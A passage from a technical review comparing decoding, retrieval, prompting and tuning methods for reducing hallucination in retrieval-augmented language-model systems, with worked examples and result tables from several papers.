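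Trap questions also test only one kind of hallucination, which is answering when the model should decline. They don't show how often a model misreads a date or adds an unsupported detail to an otherwise good answer. Those errors may depend more on temperature, because the risks of sampling add up over a long answer. The news summaries come closest to testing this, and they showed the clearest harm from sampling. But they came from a small model using nucleus sampling at 0.9, and a modern chat model at temperature 0.3 might behave quite differently.

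Neither Roig nor Farinas and colleagues measured how closely the answers followed the wording of the documents. Copying could therefore have changed even where the groundedness score stayed constant, and the apparent benefit of beam search in the chatbot experiment could come partly from copying. A better test would have one current model write full answers to several thousand questions with retrieved passages, at temperatures of 0 and 1. People would check a sample for unsupported claims, and software would measure the density of copied text in all the answers.

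## Experiments on decoding methods that favour the passages

Temperature, top-k and top-p never change which token ranks first, so they cannot correct an answer when the model's memory outweighs the passage. The decoding methods that can correct it mostly compare the model's scores with and without the passages, though some score candidate answers for faithfulness as the model writes.

### Context-aware decoding

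Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which runs the model twice for every token. The first run has the question, the passages and the answer so far, and the second leaves out the passages. The next token then comes from

softmax[(1 + a) · z_with − a · z_without]

where z_with and z_without are the scores from the two runs and a is a weight that someone sets in advance. At a = 0 this is ordinary decoding. The formula takes each token's score with the passages and adds a times the change that the passages made to it.

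Suppose the passage says that the Harrow Bridge opened in 1932, but the model's memory favors 1931. The table counts only these two years.

| | Score of 1932 | Score of 1931 | Probability of 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the passage | 0.5 | 3.0 | 8% |
| With the passage (a = 0) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 38% |
| Combined, a = 0.5 | 2.75 | 2.25 | 62% |
| Combined, a = 1 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 82% |

The passage raises the score of 1932 by 1.5 and lowers the score of 1931 by 0.5, but ordinary greedy decoding still produces 1931. The two years tie when the weight a is 0.25. At higher weights, greedy decoding produces 1932, the year in the passage.

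The method is less useful when the passages don't contain the answer. If a user asks who the architect was and the passage doesn't change any of the scores, the formula returns the same scores, and the invented name Edith Marlow still ranks first. The method helps here only if the passage makes declining to answer more likely relative to the name.

If the model scores all tokens equally when it doesn't see the passages, the formula has the same effect as lowering the temperature. It multiplies the gaps between scores by 1 + a, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1/(1 + a), or 0.67 at a = 0.5.

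### Results with a fixed weight

Shi and colleagues tested eight models on questions from Natural Questions, giving them a document that contains the answer to each question. A second version, NQ-Swap, replaces the answer in the document with a random entity, such as another person's name, and the model should give the replacement. The table shows the percentage of exact answers for three of the models, with greedy decoding and a = 1.

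| Model | NQ-Swap, ordinary | NQ-Swap, context-aware | Original, ordinary | Original, context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 9.6 | 37.7 | 23.8 | 34.0 |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 16.1 | 36.8 | 22.8 | 32.1 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 73.0 | 77.1 | 85.5 | 82.5 |

LLaMA gave almost four times as many correct answers on the altered documents, though it still failed on most of them. FLAN-T5, the only one of the three trained to follow instructions, already used the documents well. It gained four points on the altered documents and lost three on the original ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to FLAN-T5 having seen this dataset in training. Current chat models are also trained to follow instructions, so FLAN-T5's small gain is probably a better guide to them than LLaMA's large one.

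On news summaries, with a = 0.5, scores on FactKB (an automatic metric of factual consistency) rose for all eight models. LLaMA 30B's score rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN/DM and from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum. However, the baseline was nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, and the method partly acts like a lower temperature. Some of the gain may therefore be achievable just by lowering the temperature, which doesn't require a second run of the model. This doesn't apply to the question-answering results, because they used greedy decoding throughout.

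Shi and colleagues found that a weight of 0.5 improved results on every task where they varied the weight. Larger weights helped further only when the input contradicted the model's memory.

Xu (2023) repeated the news experiments and added query-focused summarization, which is closer to retrieval-augmented generation because the summary has to answer a question. Across eight models and four datasets, context-aware decoding reduced factual errors as measured by FactKB and mostly preserved ROUGE, which measures word overlap between a summary and a human-written reference. The ROUGE results are reassuring about quality, but they don't show whether the models copied more from the source, because ROUGE doesn't compare the summary with the source.

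### When memory and passage agree

A fixed weight favours tokens that become more probable when the passages are added, even if the passages don't support them as the answer. Suppose the model can already give 1932 as the year the bridge opened, and the passage states both this and that work began in 1928. With the passage, 1932 scores 5.0 and 1928 scores 4.0. Without it, they score 5.0 and 2.5. Ordinary decoding gives 1932 a probability of 73%. At a = 1, the score of 1932 stays at 5.0 but that of 1928 rises to 5.5, so the wrong year gets a probability of 62%.

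*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) reports a case in which context-aware decoding replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The model could already name Michael Gambon as the actor who took over the role of Dumbledore after Richard Harris died, and the passage named him too. Ordinary decoding with the passage gave Gambon, but context-aware decoding gave Harris.

One remedy is to set the weight separately for each token. AdaCAD derives it from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the probabilities with and without the passages differ. The divergence runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no tokens in common. If the weight equals the divergence, it is 0.05 in the example with 1928, and the right year keeps a probability of 72%. In the earlier example, where memory favoured 1931, the divergence is only 0.10. That is below the 0.25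 needed to put the passage's year first, so the model still favours 1931.

CoCoA also accounts for confidence, which it measures by how widely the probability is spread across tokens and how far the top token leads the next one. Neither method is a complete solution, since both gave the same wrong answer as decoding with a fixed weight in the Dumbledore case.

Tao and Agrawal propose a more drastic rule. If the model's probabilities with and without the passages nearly agree, and the model is confident without them, the software ignores the passages for that token. Otherwise it uses the ordinary scores with the passages if those scores clearly favour one token, and combines the two sets only if they don't. In tests on three models, using 900 questions for which the desired behaviour was clear, choosing one of the two ordinary sets of scores was enough for most tokens. The contrast used in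 context-aware decoding was rarely necessary, at least for these short answers.

Their goal differs from faithfulness, however. One question was when the United States normalized relations with China. The passage mentioned only an announcement in 1978, and ordinary decoding and all three contrastive methods gave that date. The new rule kept the model's remembered answer, January 1, 1979. That answer is correct, but the passage doesn't support it, so it is a hallucination by the strict standard.

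### Grounded Decoding

Context-aware decoding lowers the scores of tokens that memory favors. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Decoding*, instead raise the tokens that remain probable when the model sees the passages but not the question. Their method multiplies two probabilities for each token and rescales the results to total 100%:

p_new ∝ p_full^(1−η) · p_passages^η

The first probability comes from the usual prompt and the second from the same prompt without the question. The share η is 0 for ordinary decoding and can rise towards 1. Suppose the usual prompt gives 1932 a probability of 38% and 1931 a probability of 62%, while the prompt without the question gives them 90% and 10%. At η = 0.5, the probability of 1932 rises to 70%.

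The adaptive version increases η when the two sets of probabilities disagree and reduces it when the search scores suggest that the passages are poor. In one generated biography, η was 0.66 for the birth year, 1947, but only 0.08 for the word "was". This difference is sensible because many other words could replace "was" without harm, but any other birth year would be wrong.

Shihab and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3 8B, giving each the same passages and tuning effort. The support rate in the table is for answers to Natural Questions. FActScore is the percentage of individual facts in generated biographies that a reference source supports.

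| Decoding | Support rate | FActScore | Exact answers, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.1 | 71.2 | 41.2 |
| Context-aware | 65.4 | 74.5 | 42.1 |
| AdaCAD | 68.2 | 78.1 | 44.3 |
| CoCoA | 69.8 | 79.5 | 45.1 |
| Grounded, fixed η | 71.5 | 81.2 | 45.8 |
| Grounded, adaptive η | 74.8 | 84.5 | 47.6 |

The adaptive version raised the support rate by 12.7 points, about four times as much as context-aware decoding did. The biographies' average length fell only from 185 tokens to 176, so the improvement didn't come from leaving material out. When Shihab and colleagues replaced the passages-only run with a question-only run, as in context-aware decoding, FActScore fell from 84.5 to 76.5. Most of the gain therefore came from the passages-only run.

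That run might also encourage copying, because a model given passages but no question may well repeat them. The comparison included a fluency score, which stayed about the same, but did not measure copying.

### Context-Fidelity Boosting

*Context-Fidelity Boosting*, by Zhang and colleagues, adds a bonus to the score of every token that occurs in the passages. Transformers has a similar setting, but it rewards tokens from the whole prompt, including the instructions and the question. In the first bridge example, a bonus of 1.0 raises the score of 1932 from 2.0 to 3.0, above the score of 2.5 for 1931.

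The simplest version uses the same bonus throughout. The second makes the bonus larger for questions on which the passages change the model's probabilities more. The third then divides this bonus unevenly among tokens, giving more to those that the model is attending to and whose meaning is close to the rest of the passage.

The table shows accuracy for Llama 3 8B on two sets of questions. In NQ-Synth the passages agree with the model's memory, and in NQ-Swap they contradict it.

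| Decoding | NQ-Synth | NQ-Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware | 66.8% | 58.5% |
| AdaCAD | 48.4% | 86.5% |
| COIECD, another adaptive method | 32.1% | 6.3% |
| Boosting, same bonus | 73.1% | 34.9% |
| Boosting, uneven bonus | 73.4% | 32.4% |

Boosting did best when the passage agreed with the model's memory, but much worse than AdaCAD when they conflicted. This makes sense because a bonus for the passage's answer doesn't lower the score of the remembered one. The comparison doesn't include ordinary decoding, so we can't tell how much any of the methods helped.

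Some of these figures are hard to reconcile with other results. AdaCAD is meant to protect answers when the passage and the model's memory agree, but here it did worse than a fixed weight in those cases and far better when the two conflicted. COIECD scored slightly below CoCoA in tests by Shihab and colleagues with the same Llama model, but here it failed almost completely on NQ-Swap. Differences in tasks and sampling may explain part of this. But each method tends to score best in the paper that introduced it, so anyone choosing between them would have to run their own comparison.

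People also rated outputs for 200 examples, half of them news summaries and half from NQ-Swap. On a scale from 1 to 5, boosting with an uneven bonus scored 4.31 for faithfulness, AdaCAD 4.03 and context-aware decoding 3.82. Boosting did poorly on NQ-Swap, so its lead presumably comes from the summaries.

Of these methods, boosting affects abstractiveness most directly. If the passage contains "opened", that word gets the bonus and "was finished" does not, although both are faithful. Zhang and colleagues found that a moderate bonus worked best on news summaries and that large bonuses made the summaries worse, but they didn't measure copying.

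### When the passage is wrong

Giving the passages more influence also gives their errors more influence. If 1932 is a misprint in the passage, context-aware decoding at a = 1 still raises its probability from 38% to 82%. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their method can faithfully reproduce incorrect passages and warn that it makes a system more sensitive to poisoned document collections.

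By the strict standard, such an answer is still faithful, but someone using web search may care more about whether it is true.

Jin and colleagues let the prompt decide. Their Intent-Guided Decoding has a strict mode, which tells the model to answer only from the passages, and a truth mode, which warns that the passages may be misleading. The method compares three sets of probabilities: from the user's prompt, from a prompt that asks the model to follow a relevant snippet of the passages, and from prompts without passages. It combines them as

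p_new ∝ p_user · (p_snippet / p_memory)^λ

A positive λ favors the passage, and a negative one favors memory. When the passage and memory nearly agree, λ is zero. When they clearly conflict and confidence in both is equal, λ starts at +0.8 times its maximum in strict mode and −0.4 times its maximum in truth mode. The method then reduces it if the favored source seems unreliable, for example because three differently worded prompts without passages produce different answers. If the remembered answer has strong and consistent support from memory, and the user's prompt doesn't favor the passage's answer, the method returns the remembered answer directly.

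Truth mode brought large gains but lowered accuracy somewhat when the passages were right. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-32B in this mode.

| Questions | Passages | Ordinary decoding | Intent-Guided Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| KILT-NQ | Correct | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| TriviaQA | Correct | 88.8% | 84.8% |
| SQuAD | Correct | 90.4% | 89.8% |
| ConflictBank | Misleading | 15.0% | 50.2% |
| NQ-Swap | Misleading | 27.0% | 71.5% |
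| CounterFact | Misleading | 10.0% | 75.4% |

Across five models, the losses with correct passages ranged from 0.6 to 7.2 points. Averaging over questions with correct passages and questions with misleading ones gives a rough break-even point. For Qwen3-32B, truth mode brings a net gain if more than about 5% of questions come with misleading passages. For Llama 3 8B, whose gains were smaller, the threshold is about 15%. The share of such questions may well be lower than that when the passages come from a company's own documents, but might not be when they come from a search of the open web.

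The method is also limited by what the model learned in training. Facts that are newer than the training data or specific to one organization are available only in the passages, if at all, so a shift towards memory can only do harm in those cases.

Strict mode, the one relevant to faithfulness, raised the share of answers that followed the altered passages in NQ-Swap from 63% to 81% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 50% to 59% for Llama 3 8B. With correct passages, accuracy changed by between −3.4 and +1.8 points. Jin and colleagues didn't compare strict mode with context-aware decoding, so it is unclear whether their more complex method improves on a simple contrast when the user wants the passages followed.

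### Choosing the most faithful candidate

The methods so far act on one token at a time, without checking the finished sentence. Wan and colleagues found that beam search often produces more faithful candidates than the one it returns, so they tried to select those candidates with automatic metrics.

Their first method, reranking, uses beam search to produce ten complete summaries and returns the one with the highest faithfulness score. The score combines four metrics, with weights that they fitted to human judgments.

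Reranking can't help if all ten candidates contain the same error. The second method, lookahead, therefore applies the score during generation. At each step it takes the five most probable next tokens, completes the summary from each of them and scores the results:

f(yₜ) = log P(y₁…yₜ | x) + w · max h(y₁…yₜ₊ₗ, x)

The first term is the usual beam search score for the summary so far. The second is the faithfulness score h of the completed summary, multiplied by a weight w. The number of tokens added to complete the summary is l. If there are several completions, the formula takes the highest score, but Wan and colleagues completed each candidate greedily in their main tests, which gives only one completion.

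In the earlier example, the model is asked whether the Harrow Bridge opened before 1930 and gives "Yes" a probability of 55% and "No" 45%. Suppose "Yes" leads to the false completion "it opened in 1928", which a metric scores at 0.6, while the faithful "No, it opened in 1932" scores 0.9. With w = 1, the total for "Yes" is log 0.55 + 0.6 = 0.00 and the total for "No" is log 0.45 + 0.9 = 0.10, so the answer correctly starts with "No", although "Yes" was more probable.

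Crowd workers rated these summaries in the same way as those from ordinary beam search.

| Decoding | XSum, no factual error | XSum, major error | CNN/DM, no factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 43.5% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Beam search with reranking | 49.5% | 36.5% | 98.5% |
| Beam search with lookahead | 56.5% | 31.5% | 98.5% |

On XSum, lookahead raised the share of fully factual summaries by 13 percentage points. With samples of this size, that gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but the six-point gain from reranking could be. On CNN/DM, where beam search already made almost no errors, the difference was one summary. People also found the lookahead summaries the most informative on both collections, so the method did not improve faithfulness by leaving out the main points.

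Wan and colleagues checked whether the XSum summaries had become more faithful by copying, using MINT, a score for how independent the wording is of the source. Compared with beam search, lookahead raised faithfulness by 29.89% in relative terms and lowered abstractiveness by 7.27%. The two percentages come from different scales, so the fourfold ratio of gain to loss that they stress has no clear meaning. Still, faithfulness rose substantially with a modest move towards the source's wording. At the extreme, a decoder could allow only verbatim quotations.

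The balance between faithfulness and abstractiveness can be adjusted. When Wan and colleagues made MINT a quarter of the lookahead score, the summaries became more abstractive again and slightly less faithful.

### Extra computation

The contrastive methods need a second run of the model for each token, so they take nearly twice as long. Lookahead takes much longer because it writes many summaries that it then discards.

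| Method and source | Ordinary or greedy decoding | With the method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding (Xu) | 0.042 s per token | 0.077 s per token | 1.8 |
| Context-aware decoding (Shihab and colleagues) | 0.0125 s per token | 0.0241 s per token | 1.9 |
| Grounded Decoding (Shihab and colleagues) | 0.0125 s per token | 0.0250 s per token | 2.0 |
| Reranking by one metric (Wan and colleagues) | 0.39 s per summary | 0.77 s per summary | 2.0 |
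| Lookahead (Wan and colleagues) | 0.39 s per summary | 3.00 s per summary | 7.7 |

At the speeds Xu measured, a 300-token answer would take 23 seconds instead of 13. Intent-Guided Decoding needs even more runs because it uses one user prompt, one snippet prompt and three memory prompts. Boosting with the same bonus for every token needs no second run and took 1.4 seconds per CNN/DM summary, but the version with uneven bonuses took 10.4 seconds.

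Wan and colleagues avoided most of the delay by training a new model on summaries that lookahead had produced. The new model used greedy decoding and took 0.49 seconds per summary. According to the DAE metric, 65% of XSum summaries had errors with ordinary greedy decoding, compared with 58% for the new model and 53% for lookahead itself.

These methods can't be used with many commercial systems. Tao and Agrawal could not run any of the contrastive decoders on GPT-5 mini or GPT-5.2, because OpenAI's service doesn't give users the full token scores.

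### Optimizing the metric

When a decoder selects answers by a metric, a higher score on that metric is no longer good evidence of faithfulness. Wan and colleagues reranked the XSum candidates by each of their four metrics separately. Reranking by FactCC alone produced these results:

| Metric | Beam search | Reranked by FactCC |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC (higher is better) | 22.97 | 41.93 |
| DAE (lower is better) | 63.49 | 63.47 |
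| QuestEval (higher is better) | 37.05 | 37.01 |
| Similarity to the source (higher is better) | 89.45 | 89.44 |

The FactCC score almost doubled, but the other three metrics barely changed. FactCC alone would be a misleading measure of progress here, because the reranking probably just selected summaries that FactCC happens to rate highly. The combined metric is harder to exploit in this way, and reranking by it improved all four scores. But all four are part of the combined metric, so the human ratings are the only independent check on it, and they improved by much less than the FactCC score did.

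Lookahead carries a related risk because its score h, the similarity of word vectors between summary and source, favors the source's own wording. The human ratings still suggest that the gain was real, although FactCC rose only from 22.97 to 23.38 on XSum, where people saw the largest improvement.

The decoder in *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (Sridhar and Visser, 2022) completes each partial summary greedily, then uses an entailment model to score the result. In one example, all five candidates from ordinary beam search said that a tennis star had died in a car crash, when the crash had killed someone else. With the entailment score weighted at 0.2, none of the candidates made this mistake.

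On CNN/DM, the version of Sridhar and Visser's decoder that people later rated scored lower than ordinary beam search on all four automatic metrics, including FactCC, where it scored 0.219 against 0.352. Yet four annotators who rated 50 examples from CNN/DM and XSum gave it an average of 3.48 out of 5 for faithfulness, compared with 3.37 for beam search. Sridhar and Visser suspect that beam search scored higher on the metrics because its summaries were slightly more extractive. The difference in human ratings is small enough to be noise, and the ratings combine both datasets, so they don't establish that the CNN/DM summaries improved.

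## Experiments on retrieval, prompt and training settings

Many commercial services don't provide the token scores that contrastive decoders need, but anyone who builds a retrieval system can choose its passages and prompt. In most experiments, changing the number or length of the passages had less effect than changing the model. Telling a model to decline when the passages lack the answer reduces invented answers, but it also eliminates some correct ones.

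### Retrievers and generators for legal questions

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compares eight systems, each pairing one of two retrievers with one of four generators (the models that write the answers). The retrievers were BM25, which matches words, and E5, which compares vectors. The systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. Each system retrieved ten chunks of 600 tokens and ran at temperature 0.

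Software split the answers into claims and checked each one. A claim counted as a hallucination if neither the passages nor the reference answer supported it. The table gives the hallucination rates per claim and per answer.

| System | GDPR: claims per answer | Claim rate | Answer rate | Civil code: claims per answer | Claim rate | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | 4.6% | 29.5% | 6.1 | 17.9% | 45.8% |
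| BM25 + Mixtral 8x7B | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% | 6.4 | 16.4% | 41.1% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 6.9 | 4.1% | 15.5% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 7.5 | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 5.7 | 11.2% | 32.1% |
| E5 + Mixtral 8x7B | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% | 4.0 | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 4.3 | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 6.2 | 4.9% | 22.0% |

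BM25 with GPT-5 had the lowest claim rates, at 1.5% and 1.2%, yet one in five of its answers about the GDPR contained a hallucination. Its 149 answers made about 2,700 claims, of which 51 were hallucinated. Those 51 claims occurred in 30 different answers, and half of the 30 had only one. (The 1.5% is an average of the rates in individual answers, so it differs slightly from 51 in 2,700.)

With BM25 and GPT-5 on the GDPR, 20% of answers contained at least one hallucinated claim. This is close to the 24% expected from the share of claims that were hallucinated and the answer length, if hallucinated claims were spread at random. With BM25 and Llama on the civil code, the measured rate was 46% and the expected rate 70%, so Llama's hallucinated claims must have been concentrated in fewer answers.

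Answer length can hide a difference between systems. On the GDPR, E5 with GPT-4 had the same answer rate as BM25 with GPT-5 but twice the claim rate, because its answers made fewer than half as many claims.

All four generators had a lower claim rate with the BM25 retriever than with E5, although the difference was negligible for GPT-4. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), which introduced the questions, reports that on the GDPR the passages retrieved by BM25 supported about 83% of the content of the reference answers, compared with 66% for E5. The lower claim rates with BM25 therefore fit the evidence that models hallucinate more when the passages lack the answer.

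The civil code results are harder to interpret. BM25's passages supported about 65% of the reference claims in the runs with Llama and Mixtral, but about 91% in the runs with the GPT models. The generator can't affect what BM25 retrieves, so something else must have differed between the runs. Part of the GPT models' large advantage in those runs may come from better passages. E5's coverage was about 80% with every generator, so its runs allow a fairer comparison. In them, Llama still had more than twice the claim rate of any other model.

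These rates are also lower than the strict standard would give, because they leave out claims that match the reference answer but have no support in the passages. For E5 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, such claims were another 8.6% of the total, which brings the rate to about 14%. The claim checker was also unreliable. When it marked a claim about the GDPR as supported, a legal expert disagreed 15% of the time. A claim rate of 1.5% is therefore too small to be reliable, though large differences between systems are still informative.

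### Number and length of passages, and reranking

Orbach, Eytan and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Hyper-Parameter Optimization Methods for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested 162 configurations, all with greedy decoding, on five sets of questions. The configurations covered every combination of three generators of similar size, three embedding models (which turn text into vectors for the search), three chunk sizes, two amounts of overlap between chunks, and 3, 5 or 10 retrieved chunks.

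A GPT-4o mini judge scored the answers for correctness. For each setting, the table shows the gap in average score between the best and worst options, in points out of 100. The range covers the five sets of questions.

| Setting | Options | Difference in correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo, Granite 3.1 8B | 5.6 to 13.1 |
| Embedding model | Three models | 0.5 to 3.9 |
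| Number of chunks | 3, 5, 10 | 0.2 to 2.6 |
| Chunk size | 256, 384, 512 tokens | 0.0 to 2.3 |
| Overlap | 0%, 25% | 0.0 to 0.5 |

The generator had the largest effect on correctness scores on every set, but a setting could change hallucination without changing those scores much. The experiment also covered only a narrow range of passage lengths. In Roig's test of much longer prompts, fabrication usually rose with length.

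Retrieving more passages also uses more tokens. *SLO-Conditioned Action Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nunepalli, 2026) compared two and five passages on 200 questions, with the model told to answer only from the passages. Accuracy was 25% with two passages and 30% with five, while the average number of tokens rose from 244 to 609. With so few questions, the gain in accuracy could be due to chance.

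Reranking adds a second, slower check to the search. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, first retrieved 30 chunks by comparing vectors. They then used a second model to score each chunk together with the question, and kept the best ten. Compared with taking the top ten directly from the vector search, reranking raised the passages' relevance score from 0.809 to 0.852 but lowered the score for how much of the needed information they contained from 0.887 to 0.852.

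Bal and Puhan tested five retrieval methods on 250 questions with GPT-4o mini and found little difference in faithfulness. Scores ranged from 0.893 to 0.902, well within the margin of error. They attribute this to the prompt, which told the model to use only the passages and to report insufficient evidence. That is plausible, but they didn't run the test without those instructions. Their faithfulness metric was also poorly suited to this purpose, and its flaws matter more when someone tunes against it.

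### Instructions to decline

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared prompts on the same questions while changing the passages. All the prompts told the model to answer only from the passages. The second added a rule to decline if the passages did not contain enough information, and the third also asked the model to reason about whether they did before deciding. Three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters answered questions from two datasets.

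The table shows averages over the six combinations of model and dataset. Each misleading set consisted of one passage in which Setiawan had replaced the right answer with a wrong one and four that contained no answer.

| Prompt | Answered, answer missing | Answered, misleading passage | Answered, supporting passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only from the passages | 6.2% | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Also decline if information is insufficient | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
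| Also reason first | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% |

The rule to decline almost eliminated answers to questions whose answer was missing. Most of that improvement came from one model on one dataset, where the rate of such answers fell from 26.7% to 1.0%. In the other five cases, the models already declined at least 96% of the time without the rule. This may be because the output format required every response to state a decision to answer or abstain, so the models could abstain even when the instructions did not mention it.

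The rule did more harm than one might infer from these averages for missing answers. With supporting passages, it made the models decline 378 questions they had previously answered, about 205 of them wrongly and 173 correctly. Setiawan scored answers by exact match, so some of those counted as wrong may only have been worded differently. When irrelevant passages replaced two of the five supporting ones, the share of questions that the models could answer but declined rose from 2.2% to 8.7%, and to 11.5% with reasoning.

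A larger model showed a similar trade-off. *PrismRAG* (2025) reports a test of Llama 3.3 70B with two nearly identical prompts, one of which put more emphasis on saying "I don't know". The added emphasis reduced wrong answers from 18.7% to 15.5%, but it also reduced correct answers from 69.2% to 63.2%, a loss of almost two correct answers for each wrong one avoided. That may be worthwhile in medicine or law, where a wrong answer can do much more harm than a missing one.

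Instructions to trust the passages can also make a model repeat their errors. *RAG-Stress* (2026) planted a wrong answer in a passage and tested questions that the models could answer correctly without retrieval. On two groups of such questions, a strict instruction to rely on the documents raised the share of planted answers by 14.0 and 9.7 percentage points compared with a softer one. This counts as an improvement in faithfulness, because the passage supports the planted answer. Setiawan's test had a similar problem with the rule to decline when the passages lack enough information. Misleading passages appeared to contain enough, and 63% of the answers that models gave to them repeated the planted error.

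Models can refuse too rarely or too often. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, tested more than 30 models with flawed passages and found that some were overconfident and others too cautious. On tasks with several documents, even leading models were right less than half the time about whether to refuse, and larger models did no better. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that irrelevant passages made models refuse questions they could have answered correctly from memory. The strict standard requires a refusal in such cases, though a user may find it unhelpful.

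Many systems also prompt the model to cite its sources. A citation makes a claim easier to check, but doesn't show how the model arrived at it. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) points out that a model can answer from memory and then attach a passage that fits. If the passage supports the claim, the claim is still faithful in the sense used here. But the same model may also answer from memory when no passage fits, and cite one that doesn't support the answer.

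### How an automatic search works

With five settings, trying every combination by hand is impractical. An automatic search needs a search space, which lists the allowed values of each setting, and an objective, which is the score to maximize. It tests configurations on a development set of questions and picks the one with the highest score. A separate test set then shows how well that configuration does on questions the search did not use.

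Grid search tries every combination of settings, which for Orbach and colleagues meant 162,000 answers on a development set of 1,000 questions. A greedy search tunes one setting at a time and keeps the best value, so with their options it needs at most 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 3 = 14 configurations. It can miss values that only work well together, and the best number of chunks did depend on the generator in four of the five sets of questions.

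In Bayesian search, the choice of what to test next is based on earlier results. The version that Orbach and colleagues tried, called TPE, separates the configurations tested so far into good and bad ones and favors values that are more common among the good ones. *Faster, Cheaper, Better* extends Bayesian search to several objectives at once. This produces a set of compromises, and someone still has to decide how much money or speed to give up for faithfulness.

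Orbach and colleagues let each search method try ten configurations and repeated each search with ten random seeds. Ten configurations were usually enough to match the full grid search on the test questions, and they improved scores by up to 20% over an arbitrary starting configuration. The greedy search did best when it chose the generator first. Random search did about as well as TPE, probably because the generator mattered so much. Ten random configurations have about a 98% chance of including the best of three generators (1 − (2/3)¹⁰).

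*AutoRAG-HP* (2024) found that many configurations score almost equally well. Its method, which tunes a system while processing small batches of questions, needed about 20% as many model calls as grid search. *RAGSmith* (2025) searched a wider range of designs with a genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly alters good configurations. The gains ranged from 1.9% to 6.9%, depending on the subject. An elaborate search may therefore add little once a team has chosen a good model.

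### When tuning picks the wrong system

In the biomedical test by Bal and Puhan, a version of the system with no passages had the highest faithfulness score, 0.978. The metric penalized only claims that contradicted the passages, and without passages there was nothing to contradict. A search that maximized this score alone would have turned retrieval off, even though the relevance of the answers to the question fell from about 0.7 to 0.287 without it.

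Reasonable metrics can rank the same systems differently. Orbach and colleagues found that the best configuration always used Llama when they scored answers with the language-model judge, but used Granite or Mistral when they measured how many words of the reference answer appeared in the response. On one set of Wikipedia questions, Granite had the lowest average score of the three models from the judge and the highest on word overlap. Longer answers have an advantage on word overlap because extra words can raise the score but never lower it. Granite's prompt asked for detailed answers, while Llama's set a limit of 150 words.

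Orbach and colleagues also measured faithfulness, as the share of an answer's words that occur in the passages. Tuning for that score would directly reward copying. Tuning to match the reference answers can also reward it. For CLAPNQ, one of the five benchmark sets, Rosenthal and colleagues let annotators copy and paste from the passage, and the resulting answers are highly extractive. About half of the CLAPNQ questions have no answer in their passage, but Orbach and colleagues used only the answerable ones, so a search on those questions can't reward a system for declining when it should.

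The size of an improvement can also depend on which model judges the answers. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a method that rewrites unsupported claims in finished answers. The share of answers with hallucinations fell by 28.4 percentage points with Qwen as the judge, 20.9 with Llama and 1.5 with Gemma. Deleting the claims worked better than rewriting them under all three judges.

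Small development sets add another risk, because the winning configuration may have scored highest by luck. Two of the sets that Orbach and colleagues used had only 41 and 45 development questions, with standard errors of up to 0.03 on the judge's scale from 0 to 1. If 162 equally good configurations had independent errors of that size, the winner would look about 0.08 better than it was. The actual inflation is smaller, because all the configurations answer the same questions and so have some of their error in common. A separate test set can reveal the inflation, but those two test sets had only 30 questions each.

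Shrinking a large development set saves money but can change the result. Orbach and colleagues tried a tenth of the questions and a smaller document collection. This made almost no difference on a biomedical set, but on CLAPNQ, random search and TPE chose worse configurations than they had with the full set.

Tests of the legal systems show that results can change with the questions. Across both laws, BM25 with GPT-5 hallucinated in 44 of the 317 benchmark answers, and E5 with GPT-4 in 46. A team might well have chosen BM25 with GPT-5, which also had the lower claim rates. Das and colleagues then tested the systems on 142 questions written by a legal expert.

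| System | Benchmark questions | Expert's questions |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 13.9% | 28.2% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 14.5% | 6.3% |

On the expert's questions, the share of answers with a hallucination was double the benchmark figure for BM25 with GPT-5 and less than half of it for E5 with GPT-4. The expert wrote many more questions with a false premise, such as one assuming the law requires something it doesn't, but that explains only part of the change. The rate for BM25 with GPT-5 also rose on ordinary research questions about the civil code, from 10.2% to 30.8%. GPT-4 had generated the benchmark questions, so they may have differed from real ones in other ways.

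A search can also produce a policy that refuses almost every question. Nunepalli trained a small model to either refuse each question at once or choose how many passages to retrieve and which prompt to use. When the objective penalized token use heavily, the model refused 95.5% of the questions and answered 1.5% correctly. It scored −0.36 on that objective, while always retrieving two passages scored −0.02, so a comparison with this simple fixed setting was enough to reveal the failure.

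### What training can change

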